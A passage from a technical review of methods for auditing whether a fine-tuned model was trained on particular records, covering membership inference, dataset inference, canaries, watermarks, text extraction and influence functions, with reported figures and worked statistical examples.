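Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also objected to averages but proposed a different solution. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on 10,000 AI-written lessons in the style of Khan Academy, and compared about 10 million token losses before and after fine-tuning. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on the training lessons and by 0.331 on unseen lessons, so most of the improvement came from the model learning what such lessons are like.

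The largest improvements were almost useless for detecting membership. They came from terms that recur throughout the lessons, which training had made more likely in any lesson, seen or unseen. These improvements could be 10 to 100 times as large as an ordinary fluctuation, so a few of them could dominate a text's average. The clearest difference between seen and unseen texts was among tokens that the fine-tune predicted worse than the base model. Chen and colleagues suggest that as training makes the common terms more likely, it must make other words less likely, but that this drop is smaller for words in the training texts. That fits with EZ-MIA, whose score rises when N is small as well as when P is large.

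Their method slides a window along the text and checks, at each position, whether the total loss inside the window is lower under the fine-tune than under the base model. Every window counts equally, however large the difference, so an extreme value can't dominate the score. The method calculates the share of windows with lower loss under the fine-tune for several window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens, then averages those shares. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data. Windows of three or four tokens usually worked best on their own. On the Khan Academy lessons, the AUROC was 0.834 with four-token windows and 0.702 with 32-token windows.

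Across eleven datasets, the window-based attack identified an average of 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest of thirteen other attacks. Neither paper tests the other's method, and the texts differ in length (Chen and colleagues used at least 512 tokens), so the gap between 14.6% and EZ-MIA's 66.3% on WikiText doesn't show which attack is better. According to both papers, averaging over the whole text wastes most of the evidence.

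### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The most important result for model hubs may be that EZ-MIA detects far fewer training records when the uploader has trained a LoRA adapter instead of fine-tuning all the weights. Ilić and colleagues trained three models on XSum using each method.

| Model | Found at 1% false positives, full | Same, LoRA | Found at 0.1%, full | Same, LoRA | AUROC, full | AUROC, LoRA |
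| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Llama-2 | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

They conclude that LoRA protects training data substantially, but Ran and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite. Ran's team tried fifteen attacks on LoRA fine-tunes and found the models still vulnerable. The best AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.765 for news, 0.721 for chatbot conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions.

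The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. On Llama-2 with LoRA, Ilić and colleagues got AUROCs from 0.771 to 0.961, on most datasets as high as or higher than Ran and colleagues did. Ran and colleagues compared their attacks with guessing because they were responding to earlier work that had described LoRA fine-tunes as invulnerable. An AUROC of 0.775 is a leak compared with guessing, but good protection compared with the 0.999 of a fully fine-tuned Llama-2. AUROC also overstates how exposed LoRA fine-tunes are to an auditor who can tolerate few false accusations. On WikiText, EZ-MIA had an AUROC of 0.771 against a LoRA fine-tune of Llama-2 but found only 9.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

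The papers differ on GPT-2-XL, where Ran and colleagues got at most 0.603 with their default settings and Ilić and colleagues got 0.835. Different datasets and tests may explain the gap, as may adapter size, since Ran and colleagues used rank 4 and Ilić and colleagues used rank 16. In the table above, detection with LoRA improves as the model grows, but Ran and colleagues found that it improved only up to about a billion parameters and then declined. Adapter size could also explain this difference, because they lowered the rank for bigger models to keep the number of trained parameters about the same. At a fixed rank, a bigger model gets a bigger adapter, which can presumably store more about each record.

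The size of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA probably depends on the settings. Ilić and colleagues tried one LoRA configuration, and for the two larger models they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both methods. That is high for fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, but LoRA learning rates are often at least that high. The fully fine-tuned models may therefore have memorised more than usual. I expect a gap with other settings too, but not necessarily a factor of 55 for GPT-2.

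An auditor can also see from the file which parts of the network an adapter changes, and this affects how well the test works. In *Auditing Training Data in Domain-adapted LLMs*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with adapters in different places. Their test had an AUROC of 0.504, about the same as guessing, when the adapters were only on two of the attention matrices, and 0.832 when they were on all seven kinds of matrix.

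### How much a flag is worth

A flag multiplies the odds that a record was in the training data by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. For GPT-2 on XSum at a 1% false-positive rate, this ratio is 82.6 after full fine-tuning and 1.5 after LoRA.

Suppose that before the test there was a 1% chance that the uploader used the record, or odds of 1 to 99. EZ-MIA's results at a 1% false-positive rate would then give these chances after a flag:

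| Fine-tune | Strength of evidence | Chance of membership after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, full, XSum | 99.0 | 50% |
| GPT-2, full, XSum | 82.6 | 45% |
| Llama-2, LoRA, AG News | 46.7 | 32% |
| Llama-2, LoRA, XSum | 17.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA, Enron emails | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, LoRA, XSum | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Even a perfect test can't exceed a strength of 100 at this false-positive rate, so a strong accusation needs a stricter threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, the strength is 981 for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, which would raise the 1% chance to 91%. It is 43 for the same model with LoRA on XSum, which would raise the chance to 30%, and 1 for GPT-2 with LoRA, where a flag provides no evidence of membership. These figures are uncertain because they rest on few false alarms. A 0.1% rate among 10,000 non-members is only ten, so the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly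 twice as high.

When EZ-MIA doesn't flag a record at the 1% threshold, the odds that the record was in the training data fall by a factor of 99 for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, but hardly change for GPT-2 with LoRA. An uploader could therefore cite a negative result as evidence that a record wasn't used for the Llama-2 model, but not for the GPT-2 model.

The Enron row matters most for private records because it uses real emails. EZ-MIA had an AUROC of 0.871 there but found only 3.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Ilić and colleagues don't explain why. Email archives contain many forwarded and repeated messages, so some non-members may have been near-copies of members, which would have raised the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1%. If so, the test recognized text the model had trained on quite well but couldn't tell which copy was in the training data.

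### Epochs, dataset size and repeated records

More passes through the data make each record easier to detect. In a run with 1,000 members and texts of varying length, EZ-MIA detected 54.1% of the training members from a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL after one epoch and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false-positive rate. When Ran and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for ten epochs, the best AUROC approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2, but the models predicted new text worse than they had earlier in training. Ran and colleagues treat three epochs as realistic because an uploader who wants a useful model would stop around then. They also point out that SPV-MIA's original results came from models trained for ten epochs, when nearly any attack works.

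Single records are harder to detect in larger datasets. Ilić and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on increasing amounts of WikiText. EZ-MIA's AUROC was 0.870 with 10,000 passages, 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. Nearly all the fine-tuning sets in these studies contained at least several thousand records. A hobbyist may train on a few dozen records many times over, which should make single records easier to detect, but this is an extrapolation.

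None of these experiments varied how often a record appeared in the data. A model gets about as many chances to learn a record from three copies in one epoch as from one copy in three epochs, so duplication should make the record easier to detect. But a near-duplicate in the training data can also make a record look like a member when it isn't, as the news-article experiments with Pythia showed. A phrase that recurs in many records is weak evidence about any one of them, for the same reason that the common terms in the Khan Academy lessons were.

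### Whether the parameters reveal more than the loss

An auditor with the whole model file can do more than measure losses, but so far this has brought little benefit. Ran and colleagues tested the gradient, which shows how training on a text would change the adapter's parameters and should be small if the model has learned the text. On Llama-2, the gradient had AUROCs of 0.669 for news, 0.546 for conversations and 0.600 for medical questions, compared with 0.648, 0.530 and 0.600 for plain loss. Min-K%++, which uses only output probabilities, beat both on all three. Adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the loss rose did no better than plain loss.

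Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, trained a new adapter on top of the model under audit. They fit it to a batch of suspect records, then measured the size of the resulting weight change and how closely it aligned with the existing weights. A model already trained on the records should need only a small change. They tested this on image classifiers, not generators. On CIFAR-10, the method ranked member batches above non-member batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, while measuring the loss gave 0.97 to 1.00. On CIFAR-100, the adapter method fell to between 0.57 and 0.84, while measuring the loss gave 1.00.

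In a further experiment, Arazzi and Nocera compared pictures that the model had trained on with unseen pictures of the same class. The new adapter needed changes of about the same size for both, but larger ones for kinds of object that the model had never learned. So the method can detect whether the model has learned a kind of content, but it can't show whether the model trained on a particular picture. They say they are not proposing it as a membership test, and instead use it to look for hidden backdoors.

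Having the weights helps with single records mainly because the auditor can compute exact losses under both models and train comparison models from the same base. Most of the scores in this section depend on next-token probabilities. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, don't produce these, so the photographer can't use the text results to judge how well a test would work on an image adapter.

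### Setting the threshold

All the detection rates for EZ-MIA and the window method assume a threshold that the researchers set using known non-members from the same source as the members. A newspaper may have unpublished articles that it could use to set the threshold, but a patient with only one medical record has no other records to use.

No natural threshold separates training texts from unseen ones. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the loss on unseen Khan Academy lessons by 84% as much as on the training lessons. An auditor who flagged any text whose loss fell would therefore probably flag nearly every lesson of this kind, whether or not the uploader had used it.

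Mancera and colleagues tried to solve this with substitute texts. Their method, LoRA-MINT, uses GPT-4 to write 1,000 texts on the same topic as the fine-tuning data and measures the suspect model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on each. To set a threshold, it discards the extreme values, averages the rest and subtracts a fraction of the standard deviation. It flags any record with a perplexity below this threshold as training data. They tested it on six models that they had fine-tuned with LoRA for eight epochs on 15,000 mathematical or medical texts.

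LoRA-MINT's results varied widely. In the best case, it flagged 86.0% of members and 1.5% of non-members, so members were about 57 times as likely to be flagged. In the worst case, it flagged 72.2% of members and 22.4% of non-members, so members were only 3.2 times as likely to be flagged. The paper's abstract reports "precision values" of 0.77 to 0.92, but these are AUROCs, which don't measure the share of flags that were right.

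LoRA-MINT also needs known training records. Mancera and colleagues used 500 of them to decide how many extreme values to discard and how far to lower the average, and they reported whichever settings worked best. An auditor who had 500 confirmed training records would already know a good deal about what the uploader had used. Without them, the auditor would have to choose the settings on other fine-tunes and hope they carried over. But even with the settings tuned for each model, the false-positive rate on one of the mathematics datasets ranged from 1.5% to 24% across the six models.

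## Experiments on detecting whole datasets, planted marks and copied text

A newspaper that suspects an uploader of fine-tuning a model on its archive can pool weak evidence from thousands of articles, or test the model for a mark it hid in them before publication. If the model reproduces long passages from the articles, the newspaper may hardly need statistics.

### Pooling weak scores

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, worked out the standard way to pool evidence from a language model. The owner hands over suspect records and a held-out set from the same source. Somebody who can measure the model's losses then does the following:

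1. Compute 52 membership scores for every record, such as the loss, Min-K% and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
2. Split both sets in two. On one part, fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect records and 1 for held-out ones, which shows which scores are useful for this kind of text.
3. On the other part, combine each record's scores using those weights, and run a t-test on whether the suspect records have a lower average than the held-out ones.

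The regression combines several scores because no single score worked everywhere. Maini and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection in 20 parts. One score did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. With 1,000 records on each side, the combined test detected the training data in all 20 parts at their threshold of p < 0.1. For more than half of the parts, about 100 records were enough.

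To check for false positives, they split each part's held-out data into two sets of 500 and treated one as the suspected training data. The p-value was above 0.1 in all 20 parts, so the test produced no false positives. This is limited evidence that the test is reliable, since one with a 14% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 20 trials. However, their method of combining p-values made false positives less likely. They ran each test on ten random splits and used a formula that roughly adds small p-values together, so ten results of 0.05 become a combined 0.40.

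The power of the test comes from the number of records. If the average scores differ by a gap g, measured in standard deviations, and each side has n independent records, then

z = g / √(1/n + 1/n) = g × √(n/2).

A gap of 0.1 is almost useless for judging one record, because it corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.53. Over a collection it adds up:

| Records on each side | z | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
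| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| 2,000 | 3.16 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | below one in a trillion |

If the uploader used only half of the collection, the gap falls to about 0.05. The z-value for 1,000 records is then 1.12, which is not significant. The owner needs 4,000 records to get back to 2.24.

### When the held-out set is different

The formula does not account for why the gap exists. Suppose a newspaper's suspect articles are from 2023 and its held-out articles are from 2025, and the model predicts the older ones better by 0.1 standard deviations because it has more information about the events of 2023. With 1,000 articles on each side, the p-value is 0.013, the same as if training on the suspect articles had caused the gap. Larger samples make the false accusation look stronger. With 10,000 articles on each side, the p-value would be less than one in a trillion,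 even if the uploader had never used the newspaper's archive.

Real differences can be much bigger than 0.1 standard deviations. Maini and colleagues compared two sets of Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on, one from the Pile's held-out data and one from articles written after 2023. Min-K% separated them with an AUROC of 0.7. If the scores are normally distributed, that is a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations, and a t-test with 1,000 records per side would give a z of more than 16.

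Unpublished drafts are a poor held-out set for a similar reason. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a model may predict it better even without having been trained on it.

Even random shuffling may not prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them for one epoch. They then ran the 2024 test on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59.

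Zhao and colleagues blame differences in subject between posts. The t-test probably contributes too, because it treats every extract as independent, even though up to 25 came from the same post. With 25 extracts per post and a correlation of just 0.1 between scores within a post, the variance of the averages is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the test assumes, and a z of 2.24 should be 1.21. An auditor can reduce this problem by averaging the scores within each post and then comparing posts.

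Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three dataset tests on 25 models and got the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. The 2024 test got 28 of 32 verdicts right on Pythia, where it had a proper held-out set. It did much worse on OLMo 2, where they used the test questions of three public benchmarks as held-out sets for the training questions. The test flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, but OLMo 2's developer had used only those of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so six of the nine positive results were false.

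In the same study, the test flagged a set of alignment data (examples of preferred answers) in the chat versions of PLLuM, a family of Polish models. It also flagged that data in all five base versions, even though the developers had not trained those versions on it. Someone who tested only the chat models would have mistaken the flags for good evidence of training on that data.

An auditor of a fine-tune can therefore also run the test on the base model. If the base model shows the same gap, the gap comes from the held-out set or from the base model's own training. Subtracting the base model's gap from the fine-tune's removes fixed differences in difficulty. This doesn't rule out that the uploader trained on other articles that resemble the suspect set more than the held-out set.

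The test also produced many false negatives. It failed to detect one set of medical exam questions in any of the seven medical models that had trained on it, and it often missed the PLLuM fine-tuning sets, for which only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples per side were available. A non-significant result on a collection that small is weak evidence that the uploader did not use it.

### Generating a held-out set

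Most owners have no suitable held-out set, so researchers have tried to generate one. Paraphrasing the suspect text with GPT-4 doesn't work well. Zhao and colleagues found that a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUROC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 used "remarkable" and "moreover" so often.

They had more success with sentence endings. They cut the suspect text into snippets of at most 64 tokens and trained a LoRA adapter on some of them. The adapter then generated new endings from the beginnings of the other snippets. The real endings served as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set, so each pair shared a beginning.

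Generated text still differs a little from real text, so the method has to correct for this. One classifier distinguishes real endings from generated ones using the text alone, and a second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the uploader never used the text, the scores should not help. The auditor therefore tests whether the second classifier separates the pairs better than the first.

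On the blogger's posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. At a threshold of 0.05, it also correctly classified both trained and untrained text in all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tested. For four of the 16 untrained sets, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 paper's looser threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false positives.

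The generator also needs a lot of text to learn from. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained it on 2,000 documents from each source, the method missed all 16 training sets and raised four flags, all false. With endings from a generator trained on nearly the full sources, the method found seven of the 16 and raised no false flags. A large newspaper might have enough text for this, but a blogger or small publisher may not.

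In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what share of an image collection a developer used for training. They make a variation of each suspect picture with an image generator and treat the variations as non-members. The generator must be a different type from the suspect model, because a diffusion model would fit another diffusion model's pictures unusually well whatever its training data. They also pass the original pictures through the generator's compression step, so that both sets carry the same faint artefacts.

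If a share π of the pictures was in the training data, the distribution of their scores should be a mixture:

scores of suspect pictures = π × (scores of members) + (1 − π) × (scores of non-members).

The generated variations supply the non-member part, and standard methods can then estimate π. For an image model with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimate was off by 0.058 on average. The calculation took about 42 minutes on one A100 processor, while training a single comparison model would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

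The share of pictures a model used could matter in a copyright case, because US fair-use law considers how much of a work somebody used. But Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the true share is zero, so an estimate of 5% can't by itself show that a model used any of the pictures. They also tested large models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, not the small adapters that people post on hubs.

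### Comparing a model's answers

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, test for datasets of instructions and answers using neither losses nor held-out data. They take five open models that weren't trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep the instructions where fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the one in the dataset. Then they give those instructions to the suspect model and decide by majority whether its answers are more like those of the fine-tuned copies or the originals.

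The method was tested on four popular Hugging Face datasets. For each dataset, the test used 20 models that had trained on it, half of them taken from the hub, and 20 that hadn't. All 160 verdicts were correct. This is an impressive result from one of the few tests on real uploads, but 20 models that hadn't trained on each dataset are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate.

In a harder experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the method could clear models that had trained on similar data. They split each dataset, fine-tuned models on one half and tested them for training on the other, after removing near-duplicates. The method wrongly flagged two of 20 models for one dataset, three of 20 for another, and none for the remaining two. Adding more reference models corrected three of the five errors, but it often left fewer than 50 usable instructions, so a few changed answers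 could reverse the result.

Because the method decides by majority, it gets weaker when the uploader used only part of a dataset. When models were trained on a random 75% of the examples, it missed one of ten on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed at least one on every dataset and three of ten on two of them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test smaller shares, and they argue that dataset inference is the wrong tool for such cases. That may be a reasonable way to define dataset inference, but an uploader who trained on 40% of a publisher's archive has still used a lot of articles.

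### Planted canaries

An owner can avoid the held-out problem by using the rank test that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Before publishing an article, the owner picks one of 1,000 random strings as a canary and hides it in the text. If the fine-tuned model later has a lower loss on the canary than on the other 999 strings, the p-value is 0.001 by construction, whatever else the uploader trained on.

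The owner must record the chosen string before the test, or a sceptic will suspect that they picked it after seeing the results. They must also count the models they test, because testing 50 adapters that were not trained on the data gives a 5% chance of at least one false positive at this threshold.

The rank test limits false accusations, but the model still has to learn the string. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) built canaries from 121 invisible Unicode characters. Each canary has a "cue" and a "reply", which they repeat between the visible words of different passages. The auditor prompts the model with a passage containing the cue and checks whether it produces the reply. The auditor then does the same for the unused canaries and ranks the published one against them.

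The experiments used two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral. When 40 documents, or 4% of the fine-tuning set, carried a mark, the test detected it 96.7% of the time with no false positives. The models produced the hidden reply for more than 28% of marked documents. If each document has an independent 28% chance of success, the chance that ten documents all fail is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. The owner of a modest collection therefore has a good chance of detecting its use, but the owner of a single document will usually fail.

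The marks survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, including those used to build well-known web collections. Li and colleagues did not consider an uploader who tries to remove the marks, which is easy for anyone who thinks to delete invisible characters.

How an auditor measures memorisation can change the conclusion. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) examined canaries in LoRA-tuned models after further fine-tuning on other data. The average loss for a small Qwen model rose by 0.222, but 98% of the rise was in the ordinary words that introduced the canary's random string. The loss on the string itself hardly changed, so the higher average was not good evidence that the model was forgetting the canary. In a small Llama model, a score for reciting the canary recovered from 0 to 0.78 while the average loss kept rising. An auditor should probably measure the random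 part alone, and choose the measure before looking at the suspect model.

### Watermarks and training on another model's outputs

A company that sells access to a language model can watermark everything the model writes. In a simple scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the excess of green tokens. A second model trained on this text picks up some of the same preferences, so researchers call the watermark radioactive. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can be detected in the second model when only 5% of the training text carries it.

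*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test. The auditor feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and records the model's most likely token at each position. The auditor leaves out patterns that occurred earlier in the same text, since the model might be copying them. Suppose 10,000 positions remain and half of the vocabulary is green. A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text should pick about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect model picks 5,200, that is four standard deviations too many, and the p-value is about 0.00003.

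This calculation is valid only if the key influenced each token separately. An owner might instead have a model rephrase a passage several times and publish the version with the most green tokens. That wording was likely for the model that wrote it, so a similar model will also choose green tokens more than half the time, even if it never trained on the text. If its natural rate on this text is 52%, it will pick around 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000, and the p-value of 0.00003 will not be evidence of training.

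Newer watermarks don't favour any group of tokens on average. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, build on a method that uses the key and recent tokens to give each possible next token v a number R between 0 and 1. If the model gives v the probability p, the method picks the token with the largest

R^(1/p).

For example, if "cat" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "dog" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7, their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "dog". Over many random keys, it would still write "cat" 60% of the time. Someone with the key can recompute R for each token in a text and check whether the numbers are suspiciously high. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer. The signal is weak in predictable text, where one token has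 nearly all the probability and R makes no difference. This could be a problem for code or short factual answers.

Sander and colleagues report that the TextSeal signal passes to a student model trained on the watermarked outputs, a process called distillation. *BitMark* (2025) reports a comparable result for images. After researchers fine-tuned an image generator on watermarked pictures from another generator with the same architecture, they detected the watermark in 99.7% of the new model's pictures, at a 1% false-positive rate.

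Even without a watermark, a company can test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset of its outputs. Zhou and colleagues' method correctly identified all 40 models trained on either Alpaca or SlimOrca, two datasets of answers from OpenAI's models. But the auditor must have the dataset. If an uploader privately collected a rival's unwatermarked answers, neither approach can test for them directly. A similar writing style is poor evidence that this happened, because many people train on the same public collections of chatbot answers.

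OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in 2023 after an allegation that ByteDance had used GPT to build rival products. OpenAI knew whose account it was in that case, but a watermark in a stranger's adapter shows only that marked text reached the training data, perhaps through several other people.

### Copied text

If a model continues a news article word for word for several paragraphs, most people will conclude that it trained on the article or a copy of it. In data extraction, an auditor tries to get a model to reproduce text this way. The auditor gives it the beginning of a passage, or a short prompt that doesn't contain the expected text, and compares the output with the original.

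Zhang and colleagues explain why a long copy is strong evidence. If a model that wasn't trained on the text could plausibly produce any of U continuations, all about equally likely, then an auditor who tries P prompts has at most roughly a P/U chance of getting the exact text by accident. If a 50-token passage had only two equally likely choices at every token, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, and the chance of an accidental match with 100 prompts would be about one in ten trillion.

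The choices are often far from equal, especially in short or formulaic text. Zhou and colleagues show this with Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on it for three epochs through OpenAI's service, then gave the model the same instructions. In four categories with 9,157 examples, 1,490 of the model's answers (16%) were nearly identical to the dataset's by an automatic similarity score. But the model had already produced 620 such answers (7%) before fine-tuning. One instruction was a riddle about Alice's parents and their three daughters, and any competent model will reply that the third daughter's name is Alice. A longer answer that explained verbs using a dog on a bike ride appeared only after fine-tuning.

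Extraction also misses most of the training data. Even when the prompts were exact instructions from the dataset, 84% of the answers in this experiment were not close copies. A refusal or an inaccurate continuation is therefore very weak evidence that an uploader didn't use a text.

Partial copies can also give some information about training data. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, have a model complete the start of a document many times, then measure how much of the real ending each attempt reproduces in matching runs of words. They usually give the most weight to the best attempt, because a model that wasn't trained on the document is unlikely to come close to the real ending even once. In their test on fine-tuned models, the members come from instruction datasets that the developers of the Tülu models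 chose for training, and the non-members come from datasets those developers rejected. The two groups come from different sources, so a good result could partly reflect differences between the sources rather than membership.

Researchers disagree about how much weight a court should give to extraction. Zhang and colleagues consider it one of the few sound kinds of proof. Li and colleagues argue that it provides no statistically controlled error rate. They cite a 2025 analysis by Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on extraction, that advises against using it in copyright litigation. When the extracted passage is long and unusual, Zhang and colleagues seem to have the better argument that the text influenced the model. But even an exact copy can't show which file the uploader had, because a model can learn to complete a passage from near-duplicates and overlapping fragments.

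### Copies that came from the base model

A fine-tune can recite a famous speech because the base model's developer trained on it, even if the uploader trained only on cookery recipes. So the auditor should give the base model the same prompts, with the same settings and number of attempts. If the base model also recites the speech, the fine-tune's recitation is not evidence that the uploader trained on it.

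If the base model doesn't recite the passage, the auditor should also check how probable the passage is under that model. A base model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole passage in only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of random attempts. Raising each probability to 0.98 increases this to 36%. A fine-tune could make that small change by learning a general style, without training on the passage. But if the base model gave the tokens probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.3, it would produce the passage less than once in 10²⁶ attempts, and a perfect recital after fine-tuning is much more likely to come from the fine-tuning data.

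Fine-tuning might also make it easier to extract material the base model had already memorised, for example by changing how it responds to prompts. The auditor can test for this by training a few adapters on unrelated text of the same kind and trying the same extraction on them.

Canaries and watermarks need the same check. If a newspaper planted a string in 2022 and the base model's developer collected the page in 2023, every later fine-tune may inherit the string. The rank test would correctly show that someone trained on the page, but it was the base model's developer rather than the fine-tune's uploader. A newspaper could reduce this problem by changing its canaries regularly, so that recent ones are too new to be in the base model's training data.

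### Which prohibited data these methods can reach

| Prohibited data | Dataset inference | Planted marks | Copied output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse material | Only for an authorised body that holds the images, and untested | No | No, because producing the output is illegal |
| Sexual images of real people | Possible if somebody has the source pictures | Only for pictures marked before the uploader copied them | May show a likeness without identifying a source picture |
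| Private records | Possible for an organisation with many records | Possible if the organisation marked them before a leak | Possible for distinctive text |
| Copyrighted works | Possible with a good held-out set | Possible for new publications | Strong for long passages |
| Another model's outputs | Possible for a known dataset | Possible if the provider watermarked them | Weak for short, ordinary answers |

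Nobody plants marks in abuse imagery, though an offender might train on synthetic images from a generator that watermarks its output. An auditor couldn't lawfully use the BitMark test to detect this, because it involves generating new pictures with the suspect model and checking them for the mark. The method of Łapacz and colleagues has the same problem, because it would require making variations of the abuse images.

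Private records pose a different problem, because the tests that suit a hospital don't suit a single patient. A hospital could pool thousands of records, or add invented patients to its database as canaries, and test whether a fine-tune was trained on a leaked copy. One patient has too few records to pool and can't control what the hospital plants. Even a significant result for the whole database wouldn't show that the uploader used that patient's record.

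## Experiments on tracing a fine-tune back to candidate examples

An auditor may have a large collection of texts or pictures and want to know which of them shaped a fine-tune. Membership tests check these candidates one at a time. Training data attribution methods instead estimate how strongly each example pushes a model towards a certain behaviour. Developers mostly use these methods on models they trained themselves, but some researchers have tried a version on models whose training data they don't have.

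### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one text, t, would change if training had given an example, z, slightly more weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the usual formula:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the example. For each parameter, it gives how fast the loss on z would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. A little extra weight on z moves the parameters a long way if the loss is nearly flat, but only slightly if it curves sharply, because the other examples soon counteract the change. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore converts the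 gradient on z into a movement of the parameters, and ∇L(t) converts that movement into a change in the loss on t.

A negative result means more weight on z would lower the loss on t, so z helps the model predict t. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign because it measures the effect of giving z less weight, so helpful examples score positive.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and always predicts θ. Its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x and the curvature is 1. Training on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 brings θ to their average, 3. For a test example of 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. The training example 6 has a gradient of −3, so its influence is −(−2) × 1 × (−3) = −6. More weight on the 6 would pull the prediction up towards 5. The training example 2 has a gradient of 1 and an influence of +2, so it makes this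 prediction worse.

Each example has a third of the weight, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would raise the test loss by a third of 6, from 2 to 4. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives a prediction of 1.5 and a loss of 6.125. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it extends a straight line from the finished model and removing a third of the data is a big change.

### Approximations for language models and adapters

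The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. An adapter makes the problem much smaller. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses only the LoRA weights of a small Llama model, about 1.2 million numbers. That Hessian would still have 1.4 trillion entries, so the method solves a system of equations for the one product it needs instead of writing out the whole matrix. It also adds a small constant to the curvature, called damping, because the formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, and most people stop before that.

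*DataInf* (2023) introduced a faster approximation for LoRA adapters, including those for the image model Stable Diffusion. It replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses, which is much easier to compute but gives a different result. With curvatures of 1 and 4, for example, the inverse of the average is 0.4 and the average of the inverses is 0.625. EK-FAC, another popular method, treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that certain quantities within a layer are uncorrelated. TrackStar compresses the gradients with a random projection before comparing them. The simplest methods drop the Hessian and measure how well the two gradients line up.

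### Accuracy against actual retraining

Researchers check these estimates by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and measuring the loss on a test text. They then see whether the method ranked the retrained models in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

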